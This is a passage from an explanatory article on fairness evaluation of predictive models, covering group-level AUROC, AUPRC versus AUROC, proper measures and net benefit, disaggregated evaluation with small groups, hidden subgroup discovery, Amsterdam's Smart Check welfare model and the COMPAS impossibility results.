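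The finding depends on how the researchers marked the answers. They found 62 reversals in one half of the data, but only 13 held up in the confirmation half under all three ways of deciding whether an answer was correct. A second study tested an image classifier on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded pictures. There, a method that won on each of four broad types of damage also won on every mix of them, in all 15 cases. Reversals are therefore possible but far from universal, and an evaluator can check for them by recalculating the overall AUROC for several plausible mixes. Converting each method's scores to ranks within each question set removed all 66 reversals, but it also discards any real difference in risk between the sets.

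### One group-level figure for each group

Two groups produce four AUROC values to inspect, and ten groups produce a hundred. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues at Duke University, 2026) defines a group-level AUROC that uses every pair in which at least one person belongs to the group, which leaves only one value per group.

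They applied it to PREVENT, the American Heart Association's equation for estimating a person's risk of heart disease and stroke. They used the records of 166,088 people, 1.8% of whom later had the kind of cardiovascular event PREVENT predicts. They also calculated a group-level version of the concordance index, which is the probability that, of two people, the one who has the event sooner has the higher predicted risk.

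| Group | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

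The within-group figures are almost the same for every ethnic and racial group, but the group-level figures differ, so the cross-group pairs contain information that the usual report leaves out. This information is hard to interpret because PREVENT appears to rank Hispanic and Asian patients worse than others by AUROC but better by concordance. The two measures also disagree for people with public insurance, but in the opposite direction.

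One possible cause is that the group-level figure averages two very different kinds of cross-group pair. In the earlier two-group example, the group-level AUROC for both groups is the mean of 0.90, 0.99 and 0.59, or about 0.83. Because this is below 0.90, the new metric shows that there is a problem between the groups, but it gives both the same score even though only group B's ill members are being overlooked. With real data, the result depends on the number of pairs of each kind, and the concordance index counts pairs differently because it also considers how long each person was observed.

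Wang and colleagues present the symmetry as a simplification. They also warn that the figures are very uncertain for small groups and don't measure calibration. The group-level figure is useful as a first screen when there are many groups. An evaluator should look at the two cross-group values separately before deciding which group a model disadvantages.

### The area under the precision-recall curve

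When positive cases are rare, many researchers instead prefer AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. This curve plots precision against recall, another name for sensitivity, at every possible threshold. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that describe AUPRC as the better metric for rare outcomes. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim.

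Their first theorem writes both metrics in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, and FPR(t) the false positive rate when the threshold is t. Then:

**AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)**

**AUPRC = 1 − (share of negatives) × average of [FPR(t) / share of all cases scored above t]**

AUROC and AUPRC both average the false positive rate over the positive cases, using each case's score as the threshold, but AUPRC first divides each rate by the share of all cases that the system would flag at that threshold. If the system would flag 1% of cases, this multiplies the false positive rate by 100. If it would flag half of them, the rate only doubles. AUPRC is therefore much more sensitive to false positives among the highest scores.

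The formula also shows why AUPRC is hard to compare between groups. A system that assigns scores at random has a false positive rate equal to the share of cases it flags, so the fraction is always 1 and AUPRC equals prevalence. Random guessing has an AUPRC of 0.05 in a group with 5% prevalence and 0.01 in a group with 1% prevalence, but its AUROC is 0.5 in both.

The second theorem defines a mistake as a negative case ranked immediately above a positive one, and describes how much each metric improves when a developer swaps the two. For example, suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest to lowest risk, and the only two who are ill are in second and eighth place. The table uses average precision, a standard approximation to AUPRC.

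| | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original ranking | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| After moving the ill patient in second place to first | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| After moving the ill patient in eighth place to seventh | 0.625 | 0.393 |

Both corrections improve AUROC by the same amount. The one at the top of the list improves average precision 14 times as much as the one near the bottom, so a developer trying to raise AUPRC will correct errors at the top first.

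This preference can favor one group over another. In a group where few people have the disease, a well-calibrated model gives most people low scores, so most of its mistakes about them are low on the list. The third theorem concerns two groups and a model that is perfectly calibrated for one of them. As prevalence in that group approaches zero, the probability that the mistake whose correction would improve the metric most lies entirely within the other group approaches 100%.

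The theorem describes a limit and doesn't show how large a difference in prevalence has to be before the effect matters. To find out, McDermott and colleagues simulated two equally large groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and a starting AUROC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly corrected whichever mistake would most improve the chosen metric, for 50 steps. In a more realistic version, they generated 15 slightly shuffled rankings at each of 25 steps and kept the best, so gains in one place could bring losses elsewhere.

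Selecting by AUROC improved ranking about equally in both groups. Selecting by AUPRC favored the group with the higher prevalence, and in the shuffling version it made ranking worse in the other group. The pattern was clear over 20 random datasets. But the groups had only 100 or 200 members, so the group with a prevalence of 1% had one or two positive cases in each run, which is very few to judge a ranking by.

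Results on real data were less clear. The researchers trained many models on four public datasets, covering income, reoffending, law students and hospital patients, and compared groups by sex and by race in each. They tested whether models with a high overall AUPRC tended to favour the higher-prevalence group more than models with a high overall AUROC did. This was true where the groups' prevalences were further apart, but results varied where they were similar. Across the eight comparisons, the effect grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905). The effects were mild, and none of the datasets had a prevalence ratio as large as the five to one in the simulation.

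This evidence is enough to reject AUPRC as the default for rare outcomes, especially for choosing between models that will serve groups with very different prevalences. It doesn't show that every model chosen by AUPRC is unfair. The third theorem covers only two groups and assumes perfect calibration for one of them, which real models don't achieve.

AUPRC suits a drug company that can afford to test only a few molecules in the laboratory. The company cares about false positives at the top of the list and has no duty to treat groups of molecules equally. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC for cases like this one, and AUROC for comparing models with no particular use in mind, for screening programmes in which missing a case does serious harm, and for sharing scarce resources among different groups of people.

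McDermott and colleagues' advice on scarce resources is their least convincing. They accept that high scores matter more when resources are scarce, but prefer AUROC because AUPRC may neglect a group. However, if a care programme has places for 3% of patients, only the ranking near the cut-off affects who gets in, and AUROC gives just as much weight to pairs far below it. An evaluator who knows the number of places can avoid both problems by reporting, for each group, the share of people in need who would get a place.

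### Measures that reward correct probabilities

A more general test for a metric is whether it is proper, meaning that, on average, no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues applied this test to 32 measures for medical AI. They also checked whether each measure has a clear purpose, either describing statistical performance alone or properly weighing the consequences of different errors. In the published version of their review, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025), 17 measures passed both tests, 14 passed one, and only the F1 score failed both.

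An invented example with the 10% threshold for ovarian surgery shows how an improper measure can work against a group. Of 1,000 women with a tumour, the 500 in group A each have an 80% risk that it is malignant, and the 500 in group B each have a 30% risk. One model gives every woman her correct probability. The other gives correct probabilities for group A but gives everyone in group B a probability of 5%.

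| | Correct model | Model that underestimates group B |
|---|---|---|
| Women flagged for advanced surgery | 1,000 | 500 |
| Malignant tumours missed | 0 | 150, all in group B |
| Unnecessary advanced operations | 450 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 75% |
| F1 score | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Net benefit | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Accuracy and F1 are both higher for the model that misses every malignant tumour in group B. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, which contradicts the reason for choosing a 10% threshold. There is no contradiction at a 50% threshold, where the correct model would flag only group A and have the highest possible accuracy, 75%. The review finds that all measures based on classifying patients as high or low risk are improper at clinically relevant thresholds, except when the threshold is 50% or equals the prevalence.

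F1 also gives false positives and false negatives the same weight, and it ignores true negatives. In medicine, a true negative is usually a patient who avoids a treatment they don't need, so a measure that omits true negatives captures only part of what the model achieves. Van Calster and colleagues make the same objection to AUPRC.

AUROC is semi-proper, which means that a wrong model can score as well as the correct one but not better. Both models in the table put group A above group B, so they have the same AUROC. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 wouldn't change its AUROC of 0.91 either, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery. Van Calster and colleagues still defend AUROC against the criticism that it is misleading for rare outcomes. It measures how well a model separates people with the condition from people without it, but even a high AUROC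 doesn't show that a model is useful in practice.

Net benefit does take account of the costs of errors. Its formula uses the threshold t as a statement of how many false positives are worth accepting for one true positive:

**net benefit = [true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)] / number of cases**

At a threshold of 10%, each false positive subtracts one-ninth as much as a true positive adds. The correct model therefore scores (550 − 450/9) / 1,000, or 0.50, and the other scores (400 − 100/9) / 1,000, or 0.39.

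The review recommends reporting four things in most circumstances:

- AUROC;
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, with a decision curve that shows it over a range of reasonable thresholds;
- a plot of the predicted probabilities of people with the condition and of people without it.

In the example, AUROC would not reveal the model's fault, but the calibration plot would show that women with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of 30%, and the net benefit would be lower. Evaluators still need to plot calibration for each group as well as for the whole population, because estimates that are too high for one group and too low for another can cancel out and make the overall plot look perfect.

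Net benefit can also mislead when groups differ in how much they gain from treatment, because it averages over all cases and counts a correct decision to treat as equally valuable for everyone. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) examines a case in which using a model, at a threshold of 3%, changed net benefit in opposite directions for men and women. The change for women was 2.156 times as large as the change for men, so it determined the overall result. That result would be wrong if treating a man who needs it were worth more than 2.156 times as much as treating a woman who needs it. The ratio was 1.867 on the best available evidence, so the overall result held.

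## Breaking a score down by group

An average can't show which people a system fails, so evaluators also calculate the metric separately for each group. The usual name for this is disaggregated evaluation, and it has four steps:

1. Choose the groups.
2. Calculate the metric in each group, with an interval that expresses its uncertainty.
3. Summarise the differences between the groups.
4. Search for badly served groups that nobody thought to name.

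A mistake at any step can hide a real gap or produce a false one.

### Choosing the groups

Evaluators often start with sex, age and ethnicity, but a system's performance may depend more on technical characteristics, such as how an X-ray was taken. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* examines a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays. The model caught 48% of the cases in men and 46% in women. It caught 59% when the X-ray beam passed through the patient from back to front, but 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the heart's outline.

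The available data limit which groups a score can be broken down by. The same study cites a review of medical AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% on age groups.

A system can also be equally accurate across each of two characteristics but less accurate for some combinations of them. Suppose it is right for 90% of younger men and older women, but for only 70% of younger women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, accuracy is 80% for men, for women, for younger people and for older people. The gap appears only when the evaluator divides people by sex and age together. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) cites a real case, the Gender Shades study by Buolamwini and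 Gebru, which found that commercial gender classifiers made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on other groups.

Combining characteristics soon produces very small groups. Herlihy and colleagues drew a test set of 5,000 hospital admissions of people with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were 80 or older, and only 6 of those were Hispanic. Splitting the set by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories gave 32 groups, and nearly half had fewer than 25 cases.

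### Gaps that chance produces

Suppose a system is right for 90% of people in every group, and the test set has 50 people from each. The standard error of a group's score, which is its typical distance from the true value, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50), or 4.2 percentage points. Some groups will score above 90% by chance and others below, so the best and worst scores will differ even though the system is equally accurate for every group.

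| Cases per group | Standard error | Average gap, 2 groups | Average gap, 10 groups | Average gap, 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.2 points | 5 points | 13 points | 21 points |
| 500 | 1.3 points | 1.5 points | 4 points | 7 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | 0.5 points | 1.3 points | 2 points |

Every gap in the table is due to chance. With ten groups of 50 cases, the lowest score will be about 83.5% on average. If the evaluator tests that group again on new cases, its score will usually be about 90%.

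Dividing a fixed test set into more groups leaves fewer cases in each, which makes the measured differences between groups overstate the true differences by more. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated this by dividing 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All six of the common summary measures they calculated were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups. An evaluator who compares 15 age groups with 40 language groups could therefore conclude that a system's performance varies more across languages than across ages, even though the true variation is the same.

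An interval around each score shows how uncertain it is. For a system that is right for 45 people out of 50, Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval from 79% to 96%. The bootstrap, which recalculates a score on many random resamples of the data, is a common alternative, but *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable in extremely small groups. If a system is right for ten people out of ten, every resample also gives 100%, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty, while Wilson's interval runs from 72% to 100%.

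The number of cases can also overstate the amount of information. One speech-recognition dataset that Herlihy and colleagues used has 4,282 recordings but only 105 speakers. A system that struggles with one person's voice will probably make errors on all of that person's recordings, so an interval calculated as if the recordings were independent will be too narrow.

### What the corrections cost

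Lum and colleagues correct the variance of the group scores, because its error has a simple form:

**average observed variance = true variance between groups + average sampling variance of the group scores**

With 50 people per group and accuracy near 90%, the sampling variance of each group's score is about 18 squared percentage points. If the observed scores have a variance of 30, subtracting the sampling variance leaves an estimated 12. The estimated standard deviation between groups therefore falls from 5.5 points to 3.5.

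Bootstrap intervals for the variance between groups need a larger correction. Each resample adds sampling noise to the noise already in the data, so the evaluator has to subtract about twice as much. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with no true differences between groups, so the true variance was zero. The 95% intervals never contained zero with no correction or a single correction, but they did 99.7% of the time with the double correction. When the groups' true performance ranged from 10% to 90%, the intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with a single correction and 94.9% with the double correction.

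The correction can change the conclusion of an audit. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset of 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The oldest of eight age bands made up 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Without the correction, the model's sensitivity appeared to differ between age groups and between racial groups. With the correction, the intervals for both differences included zero.

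The corrected variance doesn't identify which group is badly served, and it can't recover information that the data don't contain. An estimate of zero means that the scores vary no more than chance would produce, which can happen even when one small group has a real problem.

Partial pooling corrects the group scores themselves, by moving each one towards the average of all groups or of similar ones. The smaller the group, the further its score moves. In the simplest version:

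**pooled score = average + [true variance / (true variance + sampling variance)] × (group score − average)**

Suppose the average accuracy is 90% and the groups' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points. A group of 50 that scores 80% gets a pooled score of 86.7%, because pooling keeps only a third of its 10-point shortfall. A group of 500 with the same score gets 81.7%.

Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression that estimates each group's score partly from data on other groups that share a characteristic with it, such as age. On the diabetes data, it was considerably more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Two older pooling methods did almost as well.

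These methods make estimates more accurate on average by allowing bias in the scores of individual groups. If a group of 50 has a true accuracy of 80%, the simple formula will hide about two-thirds of its shortfall on average, even if the evaluator repeats the test many times with 50 new people. Pooling therefore works worst for a small group that is unlike the others, which may be the group an auditor most needs to find. Publishing the pooled and separate scores together is safer.

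A minimum group size is the easiest rule to apply. Evaluators leave out groups below the minimum or merge them into a category such as "other". Leaving a group out disadvantages its members, who may already be marginalised, and a merged category can combine groups that the system treats very differently.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how extreme a group's results must be before a statistical test can detect a difference, which helps in judging whether the group is too small. The same calculation works for accuracy. If normal accuracy is 90%, a group of 50 needs at least ten errors, or a score of 80% or lower, for a one-sided test at the 5% level to detect a difference. A group whose true accuracy is 80% will make that many errors only 56% of the time, so the test will often miss a ten-point shortfall. To detect a five-point shortfall four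 times out of five, the test needs about 250 cases from the group.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends treating a group as unresolved, rather than as free of problems, when it is too small to test. Evaluators should report the group's score with the number of cases, an interval and the smallest gap the test could detect. If they have reason to suspect harm, they can collect more data or look for other evidence, such as which inputs the system uses and how the organisation makes its decisions.

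### Reducing many gaps to one number

Ten groups have 45 pairwise gaps in score, and 32 groups have 496. To compare systems, evaluators usually reduce these gaps to one number, and how they do so can determine which system looks fairer. The example below compares two systems on the same six groups, each large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

| | System P | System Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the six groups | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 70% | 89, 89, 89, 71, 71, 71% |
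| Worst group | 70% | 71% |
| Best minus worst | 20 points | 18 points |
| Best divided by worst | 1.29 | 1.25 |
| Variance | 67 square points | 97 square points |
| Pairs of groups more than 10 points apart | 5 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

System Q looks fairer by the worst group's score, the difference and the ratio, while System P looks fairer by the variance and the number of large gaps. Summaries that use only the extremes ignore the groups in between. Choosing System Q would raise the worst group's score by one point but lower the scores of two other groups by 19 points each.

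Another weakness of ratios is that they depend on whether the evaluator counts successes or failures. Suppose one system has error rates of 1% and 2% in two groups, and another has 10% and 15%. The ratio of error rates is 2 for the first system and 1.5 for the second, so the second looks fairer. But the ratio of accuracies is 1.01 for the first and 1.06 for the second, so the first looks fairer. The difference between groups is one percentage point for the first system and five for the second, whichever way the evaluator counts.

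Monnier, George and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Base Metric*, divide the construction of a summary into three choices:

- how to compare groups: each with every other group or each with the average, by differences or by ratios;
- whether to weight the gaps: more weight for large groups reduces noise, while more weight for small groups draws attention to people an audit could otherwise overlook;
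- how to combine the gaps: for example by adding them up, taking the largest, or counting those above a tolerance.

Mutual information measures how much you can learn about the system's output from a person's group. It uses the results in each group directly, without a separate comparison step.

To test whether these choices matter, Monnier and colleagues constructed four sets of unequal scores, each covering four groups. The lowest score in every set was 0.1 and the highest was 0.9, so all four sets were equally unfair when measured by the difference between the best and worst scores. Four other summary measures each ranked the sets in a different order.

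Monnier and colleagues then trained seven models on the Adult data and compared sensitivity across ten groups defined by sex and race. Each model was the fairest on at least one summary measure. One was the fairest by mutual information and by the largest gap, but the least fair by every measure that counts gaps above a tolerance. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because they estimated sensitivity by simple counting and, as Lum and colleagues point out, some of the dataset's groups by race and sex have fewer than 50 members. But the constructed scores, which have no sampling error, show the same conflict.

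Summaries of group scores disagree more as the number of groups grows. In 1,000 random sets of scores for four groups, the rank correlations between summaries were 0.73 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order. With eight groups, they fell to 0.49 to 0.79.

Monnier and colleagues recommend choosing the summary based on which pattern of harm matters most. For a system that predicts reoffending, where a false positive can cause someone to lose their freedom, they suggest counting only the large gaps in false positive rates. For broad inequalities in income, they suggest adding up all the gaps. These examples illustrate the choice but don't settle it, so an evaluator should choose the summary before seeing the results and publish the group scores with it.

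### Searching for groups nobody named

Some badly served groups aren't identified in the records. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging and called it "hidden stratification". In their best-known example, many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, which doctors insert as a treatment. A model can therefore score well by recognising drains and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

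Discovery methods look for such groups automatically. The chest X-ray study, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a simplified version of a method called DOMINO:

1. A general-purpose image model turns each X-ray into a list of numbers that describe its appearance.
2. A clustering algorithm groups X-rays that look alike and receive similar predictions from the heart model.
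3. The researchers assign new X-rays to these clusters and measure the heart model's performance in each.
4. They compare each cluster with all the other X-rays, and check which recorded characteristics are unusually common in it.

The full dataset had 223,228 images. The researchers formed the clusters on 22,263 of them and measured performance on another 22,281. This separation matters because a cluster that looks bad partly by luck will tend to look better on new images.

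| | 15 discovered groups | 17 groups from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 0.61–0.92 | 0.80–0.94 |
| Range of prevalence | 8–61% | 10–24% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

Prevalence could account for much of the range in accuracy, because the model recognised 94% of normal hearts overall but only 47% of enlarged ones. A model with exactly these rates in every group would be 90% accurate in a group where 8% of hearts are enlarged and 65% accurate where 61% are. But prevalence doesn't explain the whole range, because sensitivity also differed significantly in 7 of the discovered groups and specificity in 10.

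The lowest accuracy, 0.61, is partly a product of the method. The clustering used the heart model's own predictions, and one of its groups contained images that the model almost always called positive. In that group, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 2%. When a model flags nearly everyone, its accuracy is close to the prevalence, so the 0.61 mostly shows how often the model's positive predictions were right. Accuracy in the other groups ranges from 0.76 to 0.92, only slightly wider than the range for groups from the records.

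The method still found problems worth investigating. In a group with many men of high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts, with a margin of error of ten points. Another group on which the model performed poorly contained many patients with pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that group, its balanced accuracy on images with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, although only 200 test images had labels for pacemakers.

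The records did not explain some of the groups, and the groups also depended on the image model. A version trained on medical images produced similar gaps, but it found a group of older patients and no longer linked any group to body mass index. Discovered groups are therefore leads for an expert to check, not a complete list of the people a system fails.

*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) proposes a method whose groups are easier to describe. Its "unfairness tree" finds the recorded characteristic along which predicted and actual risk differ most clearly, splits the patients at the point where the difference is greatest, and repeats the process in each part until no characteristic passes a statistical test. In six models that predict death after a heart attack, the trees repeatedly linked differences in performance to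 age, sex, blood pressure and the severity of heart failure. The method can't find a group that depends on something missing from the records, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker.

Testing many groups produces false alarms. With 15 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 54%, even if the system works equally well for every group. The Bonferroni correction, which the chest X-ray study used, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% but makes real gaps harder to detect.

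The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flagged groups that are false alarms, which *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calls the false flagging rate. Its protection depends on the underlying tests. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) divided 1,000 simulated cases among 26 groups, or about 38 each, and combined the procedure with four different tests. With two of those tests, the false flagging rate was still well above the intended level.

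### Models with similar overall scores

Group scores are especially useful when two models have similar overall scores. A small group has little effect on the overall score, so the models can still perform very differently on that group. Researchers call it "predictive multiplicity" when models perform about equally well overall but make different predictions.

In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) compared two models that predict death in intensive care, a random forest and a logistic regression, across 158 groups chosen in advance. In nine groups, the models' AUROCs reliably differed by more than a minimum set in advance. Heart patients aged 80 or over scored highest on Adu Bonsu's index, which combines the models' disagreement and the death rate, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion. Of the nine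 groups, only heart patients as a whole were numerous enough to support one.

This is weak evidence about models that tie, because the logistic regression's overall AUROC was 0.049 below the best candidate's, more than twice the 0.02 limit Adu Bonsu had set for comparable models. Some of the disagreement within groups may mean only that one model was worse.

### When the audit itself fails

An audit may find no gap because the system is fair or because the audit could not detect the gap. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested this on synthetic patients so that they knew which disparities existed. They generated 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases and audited a model's predictions by 15 characteristics. For each characteristic, they took the largest difference between any two groups in either sensitivity or false positive rate. They also estimated the smallest gap the audit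 could reliably detect, given the number of ill people in the smallest group.

| Characteristic | Average gap | Smallest detectable gap | Diseases with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 51 points | 29 points | 16 of 16 |
| Race | 27 points | 60 points | 11 of 16 |
| Food security | 19 points | 16 points | 16 of 16 |
| Age | 11 points | 33 points | 0 of 16 |
| Disability | 10 points | 17 points | 16 of 16 |
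| Sex | 3 points | 15 points | 0 of 16 |

The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security, but it was statistically significant less often because the smallest racial group had only about nine ill patients. The audit could reliably detect an age gap only if it was at least three times as large as the one measured, so the result for age doesn't show that the model treats age groups equally.

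The ratio of each gap to its smallest detectable gap predicted significance better than the gap alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56. Roy and colleagues call a characteristic underpowered if this ratio is below 1, which was true of 12 of the 15 characteristics. But seven of those 12, including disability, reached significance in all 16 diseases, so the ratio is more useful for ranking the evidence than as a cut-off.

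Roy and colleagues also tested a tool for finding the cause of a gap. It changes the inputs that carry information about a patient's group, such as clinical measurements that vary with income, and measures how much the predictions change. It then attributes the gap either to the model's reliance on those inputs or to errors in the labels. The tool identified the cause correctly in all 144 cases where only one cause was present and it had the right inputs.

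When the researchers gave it unrelated inputs, it missed the true cause, the model, in all 48 cases. It reported no material disparity in 36 of them and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, without any sign that something was wrong. When both causes were present, it identified only one because it could return only one answer.

These error counts come from synthetic data, so they don't predict how often audits of real patients fail. But the same kinds of failure could easily occur in practice, where nobody knows the true cause in advance. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing and justifying the inputs before the audit begins, then publishing them with the result, the number of positive cases in the smallest group, and the smallest detectable gap.

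## What a difference between groups does and does not show

A gap between groups can be far too large to be explained by chance and still be hard to interpret. Amsterdam had this problem with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to examine more closely.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began work on a model that was meant to flag fewer people, find a higher share of real problems and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and previous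 benefits, but not nationality, gender or age. The model flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56.

Amsterdam gave journalists several versions of its welfare fraud model, along with results for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version's results for non-Dutch and Dutch applicants.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
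|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those who did not need investigating) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests a bias against Dutch ones. Non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong were more likely to be flagged than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistakes.

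The city chose the third measure because a needless investigation harms the person investigated, and officials wanted every group to carry an equal share of that burden. They rejected the fourth measure because they thought it focused too narrowly on efficiency. The third measure is also more practical, since a city can calculate it by checking only the people it flagged. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many of the people it did not flag did not need investigating.

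But the third measure divides by everyone in the group, including people who do need investigating. Dividing the third row by the second shows that only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data did not need investigating, compared with 53% of the Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, it would pass the city's test but flag 35% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating and 26% of the Dutch ones.

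When the city tried the model on recent applications, non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western nationality, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

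To correct the model, the city changed how much each training case counted. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among cases not worth investigating, it did the reverse. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. However, the groups now differed more in the share of their flags that were wrong. A gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not looked for, also grew.

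In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and the bias reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating. The city stopped the pilot that November, after spending about €500,000, and went back to relying on its caseworkers.

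Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Some of the change may be chance, because there were so few applications. The training data is another possible cause. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. A model trained on such data will tend to give risk scores that are too high. As Lighthouse Reports points out, raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but a low threshold doesn't easily explain why a different group fared worse.

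### Why the measures conflict

The same kind of disagreement had already arisen over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to get a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true, because one equation connects them:

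**false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity**

Here p is the group's prevalence. The equation follows from counting. In a group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 0.3, there are 300 positive cases. A system with a sensitivity of 0.7 flags 210 of them. If its precision is 0.6, those 210 are 60% of all flags, so the other 140 flags are wrong. These fall on the 700 negative cases, which gives a false positive rate of 20%.

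If the prevalence in another group is 0.1, with the same sensitivity and precision, the system flags 70 of the 100 positive cases and about 47 of the 900 negative ones, so the false positive rate is about 5%. To raise that rate to 20%, the system would have to wrongly flag another 133 people, and precision would fall to 28%.

Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants, in which the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants. With these rates, if COMPAS had the same precision and sensitivity for both groups, its false positive rate would have to be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants.

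Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for risk scores that nobody has yet converted into flags. They considered three conditions:

- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups;
- people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

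All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the predictions are perfect. Suppose x is the average score for people with the outcome and y is the average score for people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its prevalence, p, so p = p·x + (1 − p)·y. If two groups have the same x and y but different prevalences, this equation must hold for two values of p. That is possible only when x = 1 and y = 0, which means the system is certain about everyone and always right.

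When prevalence differs between groups, an organisation has to decide which inequality to accept. Chouldechova calculated that keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Letting precision differ has a smaller downside, and one way to do that is to set a different threshold for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a prevalence of 50% in the first group and 30% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its false positive rate to 26.9%, the same as the first group's.

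The same work suggests choosing the measure according to how the model will be used. When a screening test only leads to a second look, the main harm is a missed case, so equal sensitivity may matter most. In a decision to detain someone, the main concern is holding a person who would not have offended, which favours equal false positive rates. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient needs calibrated scores.

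### What the theorem leaves possible

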